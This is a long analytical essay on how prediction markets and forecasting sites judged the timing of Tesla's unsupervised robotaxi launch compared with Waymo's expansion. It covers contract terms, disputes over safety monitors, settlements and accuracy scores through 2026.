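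Under the "unsupervised" contract, a car would in practice qualify if it ran with no one in the driver's seat, or if no occupant was expected to monitor it. The Austin cars met the first condition on city streets. But a later sentence in the contract excluded any service in which a human, in the car or elsewhere, had to supervise continuously or remain ready to intervene. A trader who missed that sentence could have thought in July that Yes had already won.

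Kalshi's *UFSD* sets out the terms of a similar contract on unsupervised driving. The contract also mentions an empty driver's seat as one way to qualify and excludes pilots that require a licensed driver to be present and monitoring the car. Polymarket relied on a consensus of credible reporting, but Kalshi's list of sources included Tesla and Musk alongside the Associated Press, Reuters and other news organisations. A premature announcement by Musk could therefore have served as evidence for a Yes, although the other conditions would still have applied.

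### Kalshi's public-release contract

Kalshi began taking bets on a Tesla taxi service before Tesla had shown the car. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, dates the contract "Will Tesla release the Robotaxi to the public before date?" to April 11, 2024, in its *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), days after Musk promised an August unveiling. Trading on a release before January 1, 2026 began on April 12.

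The price stayed above 70% for most of May 2025. It reached a record 81% on May 17 and stood at 79% on May 28, according to BreakingAC's *Is the Tesla robotaxi public release coming soon?*, an article on a local-news site that also urges readers to sign up for Kalshi. Yes was on sale for 79 cents on May 28 and No for 25, so the midpoint was about 77%. Barchart reported a price of 68% later that summer, and Quiver Quantitative, which tracks trading data, reported 80% around the start of September.

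These numbers are much higher than the 14% on Polymarket, but the question was easier. Tesla had until the end of December, and Quiver summarises the rule as Yes if Tesla has released its robotaxi service to the public. The summary does not mention an employee in the car or define "released" and "public". BreakingAC added to the confusion by describing the ordinary Model Ys being tested in Austin as Cybercabs.

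Kalshi's settlement is unconfirmed, so the contract should not count for or against its traders, who paid 70 to 81 cents in May. They were right if Kalshi accepted the September opening as a public release, but if the full terms required a car without a supervisor, their mistake was at least as large as the one Polymarket's traders made at 59%.

A Polymarket contract on whether Tesla would launch a self-driving taxi service in California by the end of 2025 raises a similar problem. Under its rules, as Struct reproduces them, a service counted if it was open to the general public and no human driver was "actively controlling the vehicle". Tesla's Californian taxis had a person in the driver's seat supervising the software, and it is debatable whether supervising counts as actively controlling the car. Electrek's Fred Lambert bet on this market because he doubted that Tesla could complete the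 testing California requires before driverless service. The contract's settlement is also unconfirmed.

One forecasting question avoided the problem because a safety driver made no difference to the answer. On May 13, 2025, Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025) asked how many areas Tesla would be running a paid, public ride-hailing service in with its autonomous vehicles on the last day of the year. The question closed at "2 or 3" areas, the option forecasters thought most likely, at 57%.

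So people could predict the growth of Tesla's taxi business fairly well when they did not also have to predict the removal of the supervisor. But the evidence is thin, since only 32 people took part. Their final forecast still gave a 32% chance to one service area or none, although by then anyone could have looked up where the service ran.

### Was the safety monitor a safety driver?

On Manifold, the argument about the passenger seat was public. The user BlueDragon's market, *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?*, had a deadline of the end of June. Its conditions included at least level 4 autonomy, a commercial service within the city, and rides for the public without a safety driver. BlueDragon went through them one at a time. Tesla had launched on time, commercially, and inside the city, but it was unclear whether the cars were at level 4 and whether the invited riders amounted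 to a closed testing group.

BlueDragon settled the market No in early July because of the employee in the passenger seat. BlueDragon reasoned that someone who rides along to intervene is a safety driver, and called putting that person in the passenger seat "the thinnest cover imaginable". Polymarket's contract, by contrast, depended only on whether the employee sat in the driver's seat.

The user MarkosGiannopoulos, who usually argued Tesla's side, objected that Tesla had promised investors only a "pilot launch", so a small service with invited riders and an employee aboard was what it had planned. This is a fair complaint about the title, but the conditions below it had excluded safety drivers from the start. BlueDragon asked for a plausible reason, other than intervening, to pay someone to sit in every car. MarkosGiannopoulos suggested that Tesla wanted to avoid minor incidents that hostile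 news outlets would exaggerate, but an employee who is there to prevent incidents is still supervising the car.

A second Manifold market asked whether Tesla would complete 10,000 driverless rides by the end of 2025. Its creator, aashiq, ruled out any ride with a human backup. When traders pointed out that a very strict reading might disqualify even Waymo, aashiq replied that a service like Waymo's would count. In June, aashiq added that rides with an observer in the car would not count.

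In August the 10,000-ride market on Manifold stood at 45%. One trader estimated that 35 cars, each giving one ride an hour for ten hours a day, would reach 10,000 rides within a month of the observers leaving. So traders were mainly betting on whether the observers would be gone by about the end of November. In mid-November Reeves counted no qualifying rides. In January a trader asked Manifold's moderators to settle the question, attaching an analysis by Google's Gemini model, and the market settled No on January 19, 2026.

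Play-money traders who put the chance at 45% with more than four months to go also overestimated how soon Tesla would remove the human. But their forecast was wrong for the same reason the unsupervised contract settled No, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Reeves's level 4 market

In spring 2025, Reeves staked his credibility on Tesla not launching in Austin with real level 4 autonomy in June, July or August, and created a Manifold market on the question. A reader of AGI Friday replied that Tesla was talking about only 10 to 20 cars, so it could make a tiny start and "still claim victory". The June 22 launch fit that description well.

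The rules, set out in fourteen questions and answers, required at least ten members of the public, not hand-picked by Tesla, to use the service by August 31. There could be no backup driver in the driver's seat, and riders had to be free to choose their destination within a reasonable area. If the cars were driven remotely, the market would resolve No. Reeves eventually accepted that the launch was public enough, but the rules did not cover a safety monitor in the passenger seat. In July he gave about a 50% chance that people would eventually credit Tesla with level 4, although he doubted that it had reached it.

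Reeves's test was whether the car needed the monitor. If an employee had to watch the road throughout, with a finger on an emergency brake button, the car would be below level 4, even if nobody ever pressed the button. Reeves gave the example of a robotaxi that would run over a child who darted into the road. That car would need a monitor even if no child darted out all summer. A button that only asked the car to stop when it was safe would be compatible with level 4, because the car would still be doing the driving.

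Nobody outside Tesla knew for certain which kind of button the cars had. One video appeared to show a monitor lunging for the touchscreen, but the car was barely moving. Reeves thought a touchscreen would be too slow to prevent the worst crashes, so he thought the monitor might be there for another reason, such as taking the wheel when the car got stuck. The user ChristopherRandles answered that slowing down is the right response to most dangers, so a monitor who can only stop the car still makes it much safer. Randles also noted that employees sat in the driver's seat on highways, where a supervisor has to react fastest. This suggests that the monitors had at least some safety role.

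A short crash-free record would be weak evidence about whether the cars needed their monitors. By Reeves's figures, human drivers have a non-fatal crash about once every half a million miles, so an average driver would have about a four in five chance of driving 100,000 miles without one.

Tesla's own statements conflicted on whether the cars were driverless. Since June, its crash reports to the federal road-safety agency had described them as having no driver or operator, not even a remote one. But on November 6 Musk said that Tesla was "within a few months" of solving unsupervised autonomy, and in its fourth-quarter report the company dated the first tests of driverless robotaxis to December. Reeves read Musk's remark as close to an admission that the cars had not been at level 4 in August. MarkosGiannopoulos replied that by "driverless" Tesla meant only that no employee was in the car.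 That may be how Tesla used the word, but it doesn't explain why the company kept employees in the cars for six months.

After August, the market's price was a forecast of Reeves's verdict, since the events themselves were over. The price on Manifold was 4% at one point in October, 13% later that month, and 11% in spring 2026. By then, Reeves had said he would settle the market as No if monitors were still in place a year after the launch, if secrecy about remote operation continued, or if Tesla reached level 4 only later, through new hardware or software. He and the most active traders had agreed to settle it on June 22, 2026 if nothing changed. Those terms left almost no way for the market to settle as Yes, though the final settlement is unconfirmed.

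## 2026: driverless Teslas arrive, and the later deadlines settle

On January 22, 2026, seven months after its Austin launch, Tesla began carrying members of the public there in cars with no employee aboard. Polymarket's contract on unsupervised driving by the end of 2025 had expired three weeks earlier.

Molla's *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin* reported that observers estimated only two of the city's roughly 45 robotaxis were running without a monitor. The next day, in AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, Reeves wrote that he knew of at least five trips on which an empty car had picked up a customer. He suspected a one-off demonstration, like the June 2025 delivery in which a car drove itself from the factory to its owner, because seven months later he was still waiting for a second such delivery.

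Manifold's *Will Tesla's first robotaxi fare be sold by the end of 2026?* could settle Yes on a single paid ride. The car had to reach the customer empty and carry no Tesla employee, although the rules technically allowed someone to drive it remotely. A trader pointed to the January 22 rides, the market's creator asked for a second source, and the market settled Yes on January 28. Nine days earlier, Manifold's market on 10,000 driverless rides by the end of 2025 had settled No. One trader in the first-fare market had expected unsupervised driving in July 2025, give or take four months, and even the end of that range, November, was about two months too early.

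### From two cars to more than a thousand

A few days after the first rides, Musk told investors that Tesla was being very cautious but that the amount of autonomy would increase dramatically "every month essentially". More than a month later, it had barely increased. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took 15 robotaxi rides in Austin, and only two had no monitor. Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies partly on sightings sent in by the public, had identified eight cars operating without a monitor, but people had spotted only one of those cars in the previous week.

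Fifteen rides are too few to tell whether the share without a monitor was closer to 5% or 35%, so the Jefferies figure is compatible with no growth since January. Around mid-March, a trader on Manifold counted at most seven cars without a monitor, and Robotaxi Tracker showed the whole Austin fleet shrinking. Another trader linked to a video by a Tesla fan who feared the programme had stalled.

Tesla's unsupervised service began growing again in the spring, and by mid-May it had expanded in Texas, according to a summary on Polymarket. In June Tesla began unsupervised operations across metropolitan Austin, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches unsupervised robo-taxi operations across Austin metro area in Texas*. A larger service area doesn't require more cars, and some of the Austin cars seem to have kept their monitors for a while longer. On August 20, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's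 Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet there now appeared to be fully autonomous.

Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs on the streets of Austin on September 3. By then it had more than 200 unsupervised cars in Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to Robotaxi Tracker figures quoted in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (Condon, 2026). The Cybercab has no controls for an employee in the car to take over, but someone could still be supervising it remotely.

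Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the tracker showed more than 1,300 cars by December 2. That count covered the whole fleet, so it may not be comparable with the September figure, which covered only unsupervised cars. Cybercabs were running only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on December 10.

### What the 10 million miles may include

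According to Tesla's third-quarter results, its driverless mileage had reached nearly 3.2 million kilometres (2 million miles) by the end of September. The Tencent journalist 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”*, reports that this was an eightfold increase on the previous quarter. If that refers to the running total, the total doubled three times in thirteen weeks. Assuming steady growth, the cars would have passed one million unsupervised miles around the end of August.

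On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised rides, or testing on public roads before paid service began. It could include many miles of both. Tesla had already reported about 650,000 robotaxi miles by the end of 2025, before any member of the public could ride without an employee aboard.

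Unsupervised driving could still account for most of the total. At the summer's growth rate of about 17% a week, 2 million miles at the end of September would have become about 8.4 million by December 2. Adding the 650,000 from 2025 gives roughly 9 million, not far from Tesla's 10 million. Tesla gave no breakdown, so this is only a consistency check.

### The March and June deadlines

In mid-December 2025, while its year-end contract was still open, Polymarket listed later deadlines for unsupervised driving. A copy of Polymarket's *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?* from January 12, 2026, shows a 29% chance of a launch by March 31 and 44% by June 30. AutoSpies (2025), a car-enthusiast site, had reported similar odds on Kalshi in December, about 40% for a launch before June.

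The terms were again much stricter than those of the "driverless" contract. According to Struct, the version of that contract with the same June 30 deadline had reached 99.9 cents the previous September.

Prices on the unsupervised contracts then jumped to 53% for March and 71% for June, according to *Tesla Unsupervised FSD Launch Timeline Forecast*, an analysis based on a simulated panel of experts. Its own estimates carry little weight, but a companion piece, *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD*, gives the same prices and was online by February 21. The analysis puts the March deadline about ten weeks away, which would date the prices to within days of the January 22 rides.

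Those rides are the most likely reason for the jump, because Tesla had done what it had failed to do throughout 2025. Traders also seem to have become more hopeful about the spring. The January 12 prices implied that if Tesla missed the March deadline, it would have a 21% chance of meeting the June one (15 points out of the remaining 71). The later prices implied a 38% chance (18 out of 47).

However, removing the monitor from two cars did not clearly satisfy the contract. Tesla also had to make unsupervised driving "broadly accessible", and one way to do that was through a ride-hailing service open to the public. Traders holding No for March had the stronger argument, which was that a customer who ordered a car would usually get one with a monitor. Traders holding Yes could argue that anyone could download the app and that some of the cars had no supervisor. But the rules already required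 the service to be open to the public, so "broadly" would add nothing if a handful of cars were enough.

The case for Yes was much stronger by June 30, when Tesla was running unsupervised cars across metropolitan Austin. But it is unconfirmed how Polymarket settled the two contracts, or whether anyone formally disputed the meaning of "broadly accessible".

How accurate the prices look depends heavily on how the two questions settle. A launch by March would also count as a launch by June, so there are three possible combinations. The table gives the average Brier score of the two prices in each case. Answering 50% to both questions would score 0.25.

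| Settlement | Prices on January 12 (29% and 44%) | Later prices (53% and 71%) |
|---|---|---|
| March No, June No | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| March No, June Yes | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| March Yes, June Yes | 0.41 | 0.15 |

In the middle row, which best fits events in Austin, the jump made traders more accurate about June and less accurate about March by nearly the same amount. If Polymarket settled both markets as No, traders badly overreacted to a couple of cars.

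### California

Polymarket also opened a market on whether Tesla would launch a self-driving taxi service in California by June 30, 2026, on much the same terms as the 2025 version. Yes stood at 13% in mid-May and 11% on May 18, according to Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket prices. By mid-June, Yes was trading at about 5 cents, according to Struct.

The price could have fallen that far without any bad news, because less time remained. If a launch is equally likely on any day and has a 13% chance over six and a half weeks, it has only about a 5% chance over the last two and a half.

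Even 13% was probably too high. Tesla needed approvals from both the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission. According to a summary on Polymarket, Tesla held a testing permit but had reported no autonomous miles in California for 2025. The state required 50,000 supervised miles before granting a permit for driverless deployment. Tesla could hardly have driven those miles, applied, and won both approvals in six weeks.

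Someone who bought No at 87 cents in mid-May stood to gain about 15% by the end of June, far more than a savings account would pay, so the cost of tying up money doesn't explain the price. But the market was small, with only 522 traders and $108,000 in total volume by mid-June, so traders couldn't earn much by correcting the price.

The low price also suggests that traders counted supervising from the driver's seat as "actively controlling the vehicle", though the phrase is disputable. Otherwise, Tesla's existing service in the San Francisco Bay Area would have been a strong case for Yes, and the price would have been much higher. The contract almost certainly settled No, since the unsupervised cars that Condon counted in September were all in Texas and Florida.

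### How late Tesla was

The table measures from June 22, 2025, the date Musk had set for the Austin launch.

| Milestone | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First public rides with no employee aboard | January 22, 2026 | 7 months |
| Unsupervised service across metropolitan Austin | June 2026 | about 12 months |
| Austin fleet apparently all unsupervised | by August 20, 2026 | about 14 months |
| First Cybercabs in service | September 3, 2026 | just over 14 months |
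| Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars | forecast for about April to June 2027 | 21 to 24 months |

Musk's June 2025 promise did not cover the Cybercab or customers' cars, so the last two rows show how long those products took rather than how late they were. The first row slightly understates Tesla's delay. Musk had said the service would start with 10 to 20 cars, but in January only about two were running without a monitor. Tesla still seems to have had fewer than ten in mid-March and had more than 200 by early September, so it delivered what Musk had described between nine and fourteen months late.

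Musk first announced the June date in January 2025, about five months ahead. The first rides without a monitor came about twelve months after the announcement, 2.4 times as long as he had allowed, which fits his biographer's rule that he is wrong by a factor of two or three. By the stricter measure of 10 to 20 cars, the wait was roughly three to four times as long as promised.

The same ambiguity determines whether traders who bought Yes on unsupervised driving by the end of 2025 were off by weeks or months. Tesla removed its first monitors three weeks after that deadline, but it did not offer unsupervised service across metropolitan Austin for another five months.

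### Reeves's camera-only prediction

The delay was still shorter than some sceptics had expected. In his January post, Reeves revised his prediction that Tesla would not reach level 4 without lidar. Claiming "retroactive wiggle room", he said he had meant lidar or at least another year or so of general progress in AI. He added that he would be "officially super wrong" if Tesla achieved level 4 with cameras alone by summer 2026.

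Reeves saw three plausible explanations for what Tesla was doing in Austin. It might have solved self-driving and be expanding cautiously, it might be getting there gradually, or it might be nowhere near and arranging demonstrations that it could present as milestones. In support of the third explanation, he noted that the longest run by a Tesla owner without touching the controls was about 13,000 miles. For a fair comparison, he thought a Waymo would go at least 100,000 miles between moments when a human supervisor would have stepped in, unless one made odd assumptions.

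That third explanation became hard to defend as the mileage grew. If Tesla's robotaxis had needed a human to prevent a crash every 13,000 miles, they would have needed one about 150 times in their first 2 million unsupervised miles. Tesla probably could not have hidden so many crashes in six cities while adding cars every week. But this calculation assumes that robotaxis are no safer than customers' cars, and they may be safer because they stay within areas Tesla has chosen.

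Remote supervisors could have prevented the crashes, and Reeves had long suspected that Tesla might be using them. Then he saw a video of a robotaxi that had driven into a construction zone with no employee aboard. When the passenger called customer support, nobody seemed to take over and drive the car out. Reeves wrote on Manifold that secret remote supervision suddenly seemed "a lot less likely". The fleet's growth is further evidence against secret supervision, since employing one watcher per car is affordable for two cars but expensive for hundreds.

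Reeves also expected a level 4 car to be at least as safe as a human driver, which the SAE standard does not require. Traders in his market discussed an analysis that put Tesla's robotaxis at 40,000 miles between incidents in October 2025 and 417,000 in February 2026. The later figure was apparently still worse than that of human drivers, even excluding minor parking-lot damage and crashes in which the robotaxi was stationary. It must also be based on few incidents, because Tesla had driven so few miles by February.

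Reeves was probably wrong by the SAE definition, because Tesla appears to have been running a camera-only service without human supervisors in a limited area in August and September 2026. He has a better defence under his own safety condition, since nothing yet shows that the cars drive as safely as human drivers. He had not conceded by May, before his deadline, and I could not confirm whether he has since.

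### Musk's forecast for 2027

Some traders had already learned to discount Musk's larger numbers. In spring 2025 he claimed that more than a million Teslas would be driving themselves in the second half of 2026. In May 2026, a Manifold (2025) market on several of his promises, with only eleven traders, gave this one less than a 2% chance. The traders were right. To keep the promise, Tesla would have needed more than 700 times as many robotaxis as it had in December.

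Tesla's more modest targets also slipped. In April 2026, it aimed to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the fourth quarter and run robotaxis in about a dozen states by the end of the year, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD & Robotaxi Roadmap* (2026), a vendor's blog post. At the start of December, the great majority of its robotaxis were still in Texas and Florida.

On the October earnings call, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, moved the date for customers' cars to "somewhere around Q2 next year". The new target was five to eight months away, just as the previous one had been in April. Some owners will have to wait longer because their cars have an older computer, Hardware 3, which cannot support unsupervised driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla did not answer a question about when these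 owners would find out whether they could have a free upgrade.

At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, 2026). He said he would be "shocked" if it did not, but that availability would depend on regulators (trend.at, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*, 2026).

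Unlike most of Musk's forecasts, this one comes with a probability. If it fails, its Brier score will be 0.98, almost the worst possible. But it would be difficult to write a contract on it, because Musk forecast that the software would be capable of working everywhere. Tesla could claim success even in countries that forbid driverless cars, where nobody could easily check the claim.

Musk was more careful about the Cybercab at the same meeting, saying that Tesla would sell only "a few" in December and more in 2027. One reason, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), is that Tesla's staff still move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do so is unfinished. Elluswamy's date for customers' cars would suit a deadline contract better, because by the end of June 2027 owners will know whether they still have to watch the road.

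## Waymo and other operators: a comparison with Tesla

Almost every contract since 2024 has been about Tesla, so traders may have misjudged driverless cars in general or only Tesla. Forecasts about other operators can help show which, but these forecasts are few, and most come from sites where nobody bets real money.

### How fast Waymo grew

Waymo has the longest public record. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from the company's posts (Waymo, 2023; Waymo, 2024) and its *Year in review 2024* (2024). The June 2025 figure comes from Contrary Research, which writes for investors, and the 2025 total comes from eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates*. The 2026 rows draw on The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major US markets* (2026), Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*, and two analyses discussed below. The San Francisco Bay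 Area counts as one area throughout.

| Date | Areas served | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Phoenix | First rides open to the public |
| August 2023 | Phoenix and San Francisco | Over 10,000 rides a week |
| June 2024 | 3 | Over 50,000 rides a week |
| December 2024 | 4 | Over 4 million rides during the year |
| June 2025 | 4, with Atlanta due that summer | Over 250,000 rides a week |
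| December 2025 | 5 | 14 million rides during the year |
| February 2026 | 10, four of them just starting | Over 400,000 rides a week |
| April to June 2026 | at least 10 | 3.9 million miles a week |
| September 2026 | 14 | About 357,000 rides a week in California alone |

Waymo took almost three years to reach 10,000 rides a week, then grew fivefold in ten months and fivefold again in the following year. Growth has since slowed, at least in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that weekly rides there in September 2026 were only about 8% above April's peak.

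Waymo, like Tesla, sets optimistic targets. It looks unlikely to reach its target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In the spring, its Californian cars drove about 6.7 miles per ride, including empty miles. If the ratio was similar elsewhere, 3.9 million miles a week meant roughly 580,000 rides, so Waymo needed to increase its weekly rides by about 70% in six months. Its Californian rides grew by about 10% between the spring and September.

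### Forecasts of new cities

In August 2024, when Waymo served San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, a Manifold user asked *Which new cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?* A metropolitan area counted if the public could hail a ride in at least part of it. The answers for Austin and Atlanta resolved Yes. The table compares Manifold's prices by November 2024 and by May 2025 with the dates when service began.

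| Area | By November 2024 | By May 2025 | Waymo's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 92% | settled Yes | by spring 2025 |
| Atlanta | 90% | 75% | 2025 |
| Washington | 37% | 3% | not by September 2026 |
| Houston | 27% | 7% | February 2026 |
| San Antonio | 21% | 5% | February 2026 |
| Miami | 20% | 18% | early 2026 |
| Dallas | 18% | 16% | February 2026 |
| San Diego | 16% | 17% | September 2026 |

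Five other areas also had prices by November 2024, from 26% for Charlotte down to 6% for New York, and all five settled No. Together, the thirteen prices implied 3.8 openings, and two happened, so traders were too early, but not by much. If the prices had been exactly right and the areas independent of one another, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that none of the eleven less likely areas opened. Only five people had traded by November 2024.

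Prices were further off in spring 2025, after Austin opened. At one point Manifold traders put San Diego at 51% and Miami at 44%, although Waymo had said the previous December that it would open to riders in Miami in 2026. Traders were more optimistic about the timing than Waymo, which then kept to its timetable, whereas they had usually expected less from Tesla than it promised.

Four of the cities whose markets settled No got service within about two months of the deadline, but in at least some of them it was limited to selected riders at first. In San Antonio, the general public couldn't ride until October 14, 2026 (Waymo, 2026), so the launch there was either two months late or more than nine months late, depending on whether service for selected riders counts.

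In a second Manifold market, *How many cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?*, traders bet on the total number of metropolitan areas with paid, driverless, public service. An early price, again from five traders, implied a 42% chance of eight or more. The answer under the rules was six, because government statisticians treat San Francisco and San Jose as separate areas. JoshYou, who wrote the question, bought shares in "4–5" late in the year and then admitted misreading the question.

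Forecasters did better on Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025), which opened in May 2025 on the same day as the site's question about Tesla. It settled at "6 or 7", an answer forecasters gave an 83% chance in their final forecast. The result again depended on San Jose, without which the count would have been five. The site announced in November that San Jose counted separately, which partly explains the high final figure.

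Another forecast was close from early on. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states* (2024) asked how many states would have Waymo rides open to the public with no employee aboard. An early median from 31 people was 4.12, when Waymo served two or three states. The forecast barely moved, and Metaculus later showed 4.24 from 74 people. By January 1, 2026, Waymo served four states: California, Arizona, Texas and Georgia.

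For the end of 2027, many forecasts look too low rather than too high. Good Judgment Open asked the same metropolitan-area question for that date and stopped taking forecasts on January 1, 2026. The crowd gave a 42% chance to thirteen areas or fewer. Waymo passed thirteen in September 2026, so forecasts in that range will be too low unless it withdraws from some areas. The site did not score the question, so forecasters had little reason to update their answers.

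Forecasters were too early about 2025 and look too late about 2027, possibly because they expected steady growth. Waymo's growth was uneven: it added two areas in the sixteen months to December 2025, then five in the next two months.

### Freeways, airports and weekly rides

Manifold's *Will Waymo give public driverless rides on any SF freeways* had unusually careful terms. To settle Yes, Waymo had to intentionally take someone other than an employee at least one kilometre along a freeway in or next to San Francisco, with no driver, by the end of 2024. The terms also defined a freeway, including the barrier between opposing traffic. In August 2024 Waymo began testing on these freeways with employees as passengers, in what TechCrunch called "less than a handful" of cars, and the market later settled No.

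Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reported that Waymo began offering freeway rides to some paying customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025. This was more than ten months after the deadline. Waymo had carried the public on city streets since 2020, but it still took about fifteen months to get from driverless freeway tests to a public service. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that week that no rival had begun driverless freeway service.

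The same launch surprised some traders. Manifold's *Will I be able to hail a driverless autonomous vehicle* was about a ride between San Francisco and Palo Alto by the end of 2025. One trader noted that Waymo's service areas were still about 15 miles apart and asked whether closing the gap was a priority. "No, not really," another replied. Waymo then joined the two areas in a single step and also began serving San Jose's airport.

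Manifold's question about San Francisco's airport, *Will Waymo give public driverless rides to/from SFO airport pickup/dropoff*, stood at 33% for the end of 2025. It did not count rides to or from the rental-car station, a short train ride from the terminals. A similar question about Los Angeles airport, listed beside Manifold's *When will I be able to call a Waymo*, was at 44% by January 2025. Neither resolution is confirmed, so these prices don't show whether traders expected airport service too early.

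Traders may have predicted Waymo's growth in rides better than its geographic expansion. Waymo reached 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. Early traders on Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2025?* put the chance of between 400,000 and 800,000 at 63%, and the chance of more than that at 18%. It is unconfirmed how the market settled, but Waymo was above 400,000 by late February 2026. The traders' forecast was therefore at most about two months early, which is a good result for a forecast of at least fourfold growth.

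### Cruise, Zoox and WeRide

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, shows that a robotaxi service can launch and still fail. It began offering San Francisco residents rides in early 2022, in a handful of driverless cars and only at certain hours of the night (Hetzner, 2022, *Waymo's 'free' driverless cars arrive in San Francisco's trillion-dollar robotaxi battleground*). In 2023 the Californian authorities ordered its cars off the road. Cruise shut down in December 2024, according to InsideEVs.

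A contract on whether Cruise would carry the public by the end of 2022 could have resolved Yes, and Cruise's later suspension would not have changed the result. The Metaculus user lbiii instead asked whether Cruise would be running a driverless service anywhere in the United States on January 1, 2026. The forecast was 0.1% in autumn 2025, which is not evidence of foresight because the company had been gone for most of a year. But lbiii's wording is better for measuring progress, because a service counts only if it is still running on the specified date.

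Hubbard reports that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. A contract on "freeway rides by June 30" would have settled Yes, while one on "freeway rides on June 30" would have settled No. Nearly all the Tesla contracts use "by", which can only make the technology look better, since a company has to succeed just once.

Zoox has received less attention. Barnett's Las Vegas question expired before Zoox opened there on September 10, 2025. It covered any driverless service in the city, so it is a poor measure of expectations for Zoox in particular.

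Chinese operators have received even less attention. Metaculus' *When will WeRide begin testing their autonomous and fully driverless taxis* (2021) asked when WeRide would start driverless tests in California. The median answer was June 2025, but Metaculus dates the event to April 12, 2021, ten weeks after the question opened. The median was more than four years too pessimistic, the largest error in this group. However, only eleven people answered, and running a test is much easier than running a taxi service.

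There is even less evidence from real-money markets. Polymarket offered nine contracts on cities where Waymo might launch by June 30, 2026, and Accrue's *Which cities will Waymo launch in by June 30?* puts their combined volume at $239,000. According to the same site, traders bet about fifty times as much on Tesla's June 2025 contract alone. The Waymo contracts excluded invitation-only services, and their settlements are unconfirmed.

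This evidence is too limited to support a general claim that prediction markets expected driverless cars too soon. The Waymo forecasts erred in both directions, and several were close. They also concerned an easier question, because Waymo had already removed its supervisors in 2020. Traders were most clearly wrong about when Tesla would do the same, and forecasts about Waymo's eleventh city don't show whether people underestimate how long it takes to remove supervisors for the first time.

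An older Good Judgment Open question, *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017), comes closer. The forecast started at about 75% and was at 15% when the question settled Yes. In December 2017 the organisers announced that Waymo's Early Rider Program, as it then stood, did not count, but in March 2018 they settled the question as Yes because of a launch through that programme. Forecasters who had taken the announcement seriously had good reason to say No.

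If the rules had required rides open to everyone with no employee in the car, the answer would have been No, because Waymo didn't offer these until October 2020, more than two years after the deadline. By that standard, the crowd's first forecast of 75% was much too optimistic. This is only one question, but it suggests that people misjudged when Waymo would remove the human from the car, as they did with Tesla.

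### Tesla against Waymo

Musk has often declared the contest with Waymo over, and in late 2025 he told a Google executive that Waymo "never really had a chance". Tesla then had about 30 robotaxis in Austin and 120 in the Bay Area, all with an employee in the front seat, while Waymo had more than 2,500, according to Sherwood News' *Elon Musk tells Google executive that Waymo never really had a chance*. Musk had promised 500 in Austin and 1,000 in the Bay Area by the end of the year. By September 2026, 420 Tesla autonomous vehicles were registered in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

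Musk had some evidence when he declared a win over Waymo in October 2026. Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor in the week ending October 18, up 30% on the week before, while Waymo's weekly average there was 406,000. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Waymo's figure was an average for April to June, because the company publishes its mileage about three months late. Across all cities, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in those months, and Tesla's best week was 558,000. This sevenfold gap probably understates Waymo's lead, because Waymo's figure is from the spring and Tesla's is from the autumn.

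Measured in time, Tesla is a little over two years behind Waymo. Waymo's cars in California drove 6.7 to 8.2 miles per ride in 2026. At that rate, 558,000 miles corresponds to roughly 70,000 to 80,000 rides a week, a level Waymo reached in the summer of 2024. Tesla is growing much faster, but from a much smaller base.

Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* turns the rivalry into a bet. James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, wrote the terms, and 498 people had traded on it by May. A ride counts under these conditions:

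- nobody uses the steering wheel, pedals or other direct controls inside the car
- nobody in the car is actively monitoring the driving, ready to intervene
- the distance is not trivial, so crossing a car park does not count
- the car does not run on a fixed track, like the tunnel shuttle in Las Vegas

Rides in any Tesla count, not just those in robotaxis. Grugett will wait until both companies report their figures or the result is extremely clear, and will otherwise make an informed guess in January 2028.

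Traders had priced the 2025 version of the question at 4%. The 2026 version was at 31% early in the year, according to one trader, but fell to 15% by March and 13% by May. The 31% price was very generous to Tesla, which would have had to go from almost no qualifying rides to more than Waymo's roughly 14 million within a year.

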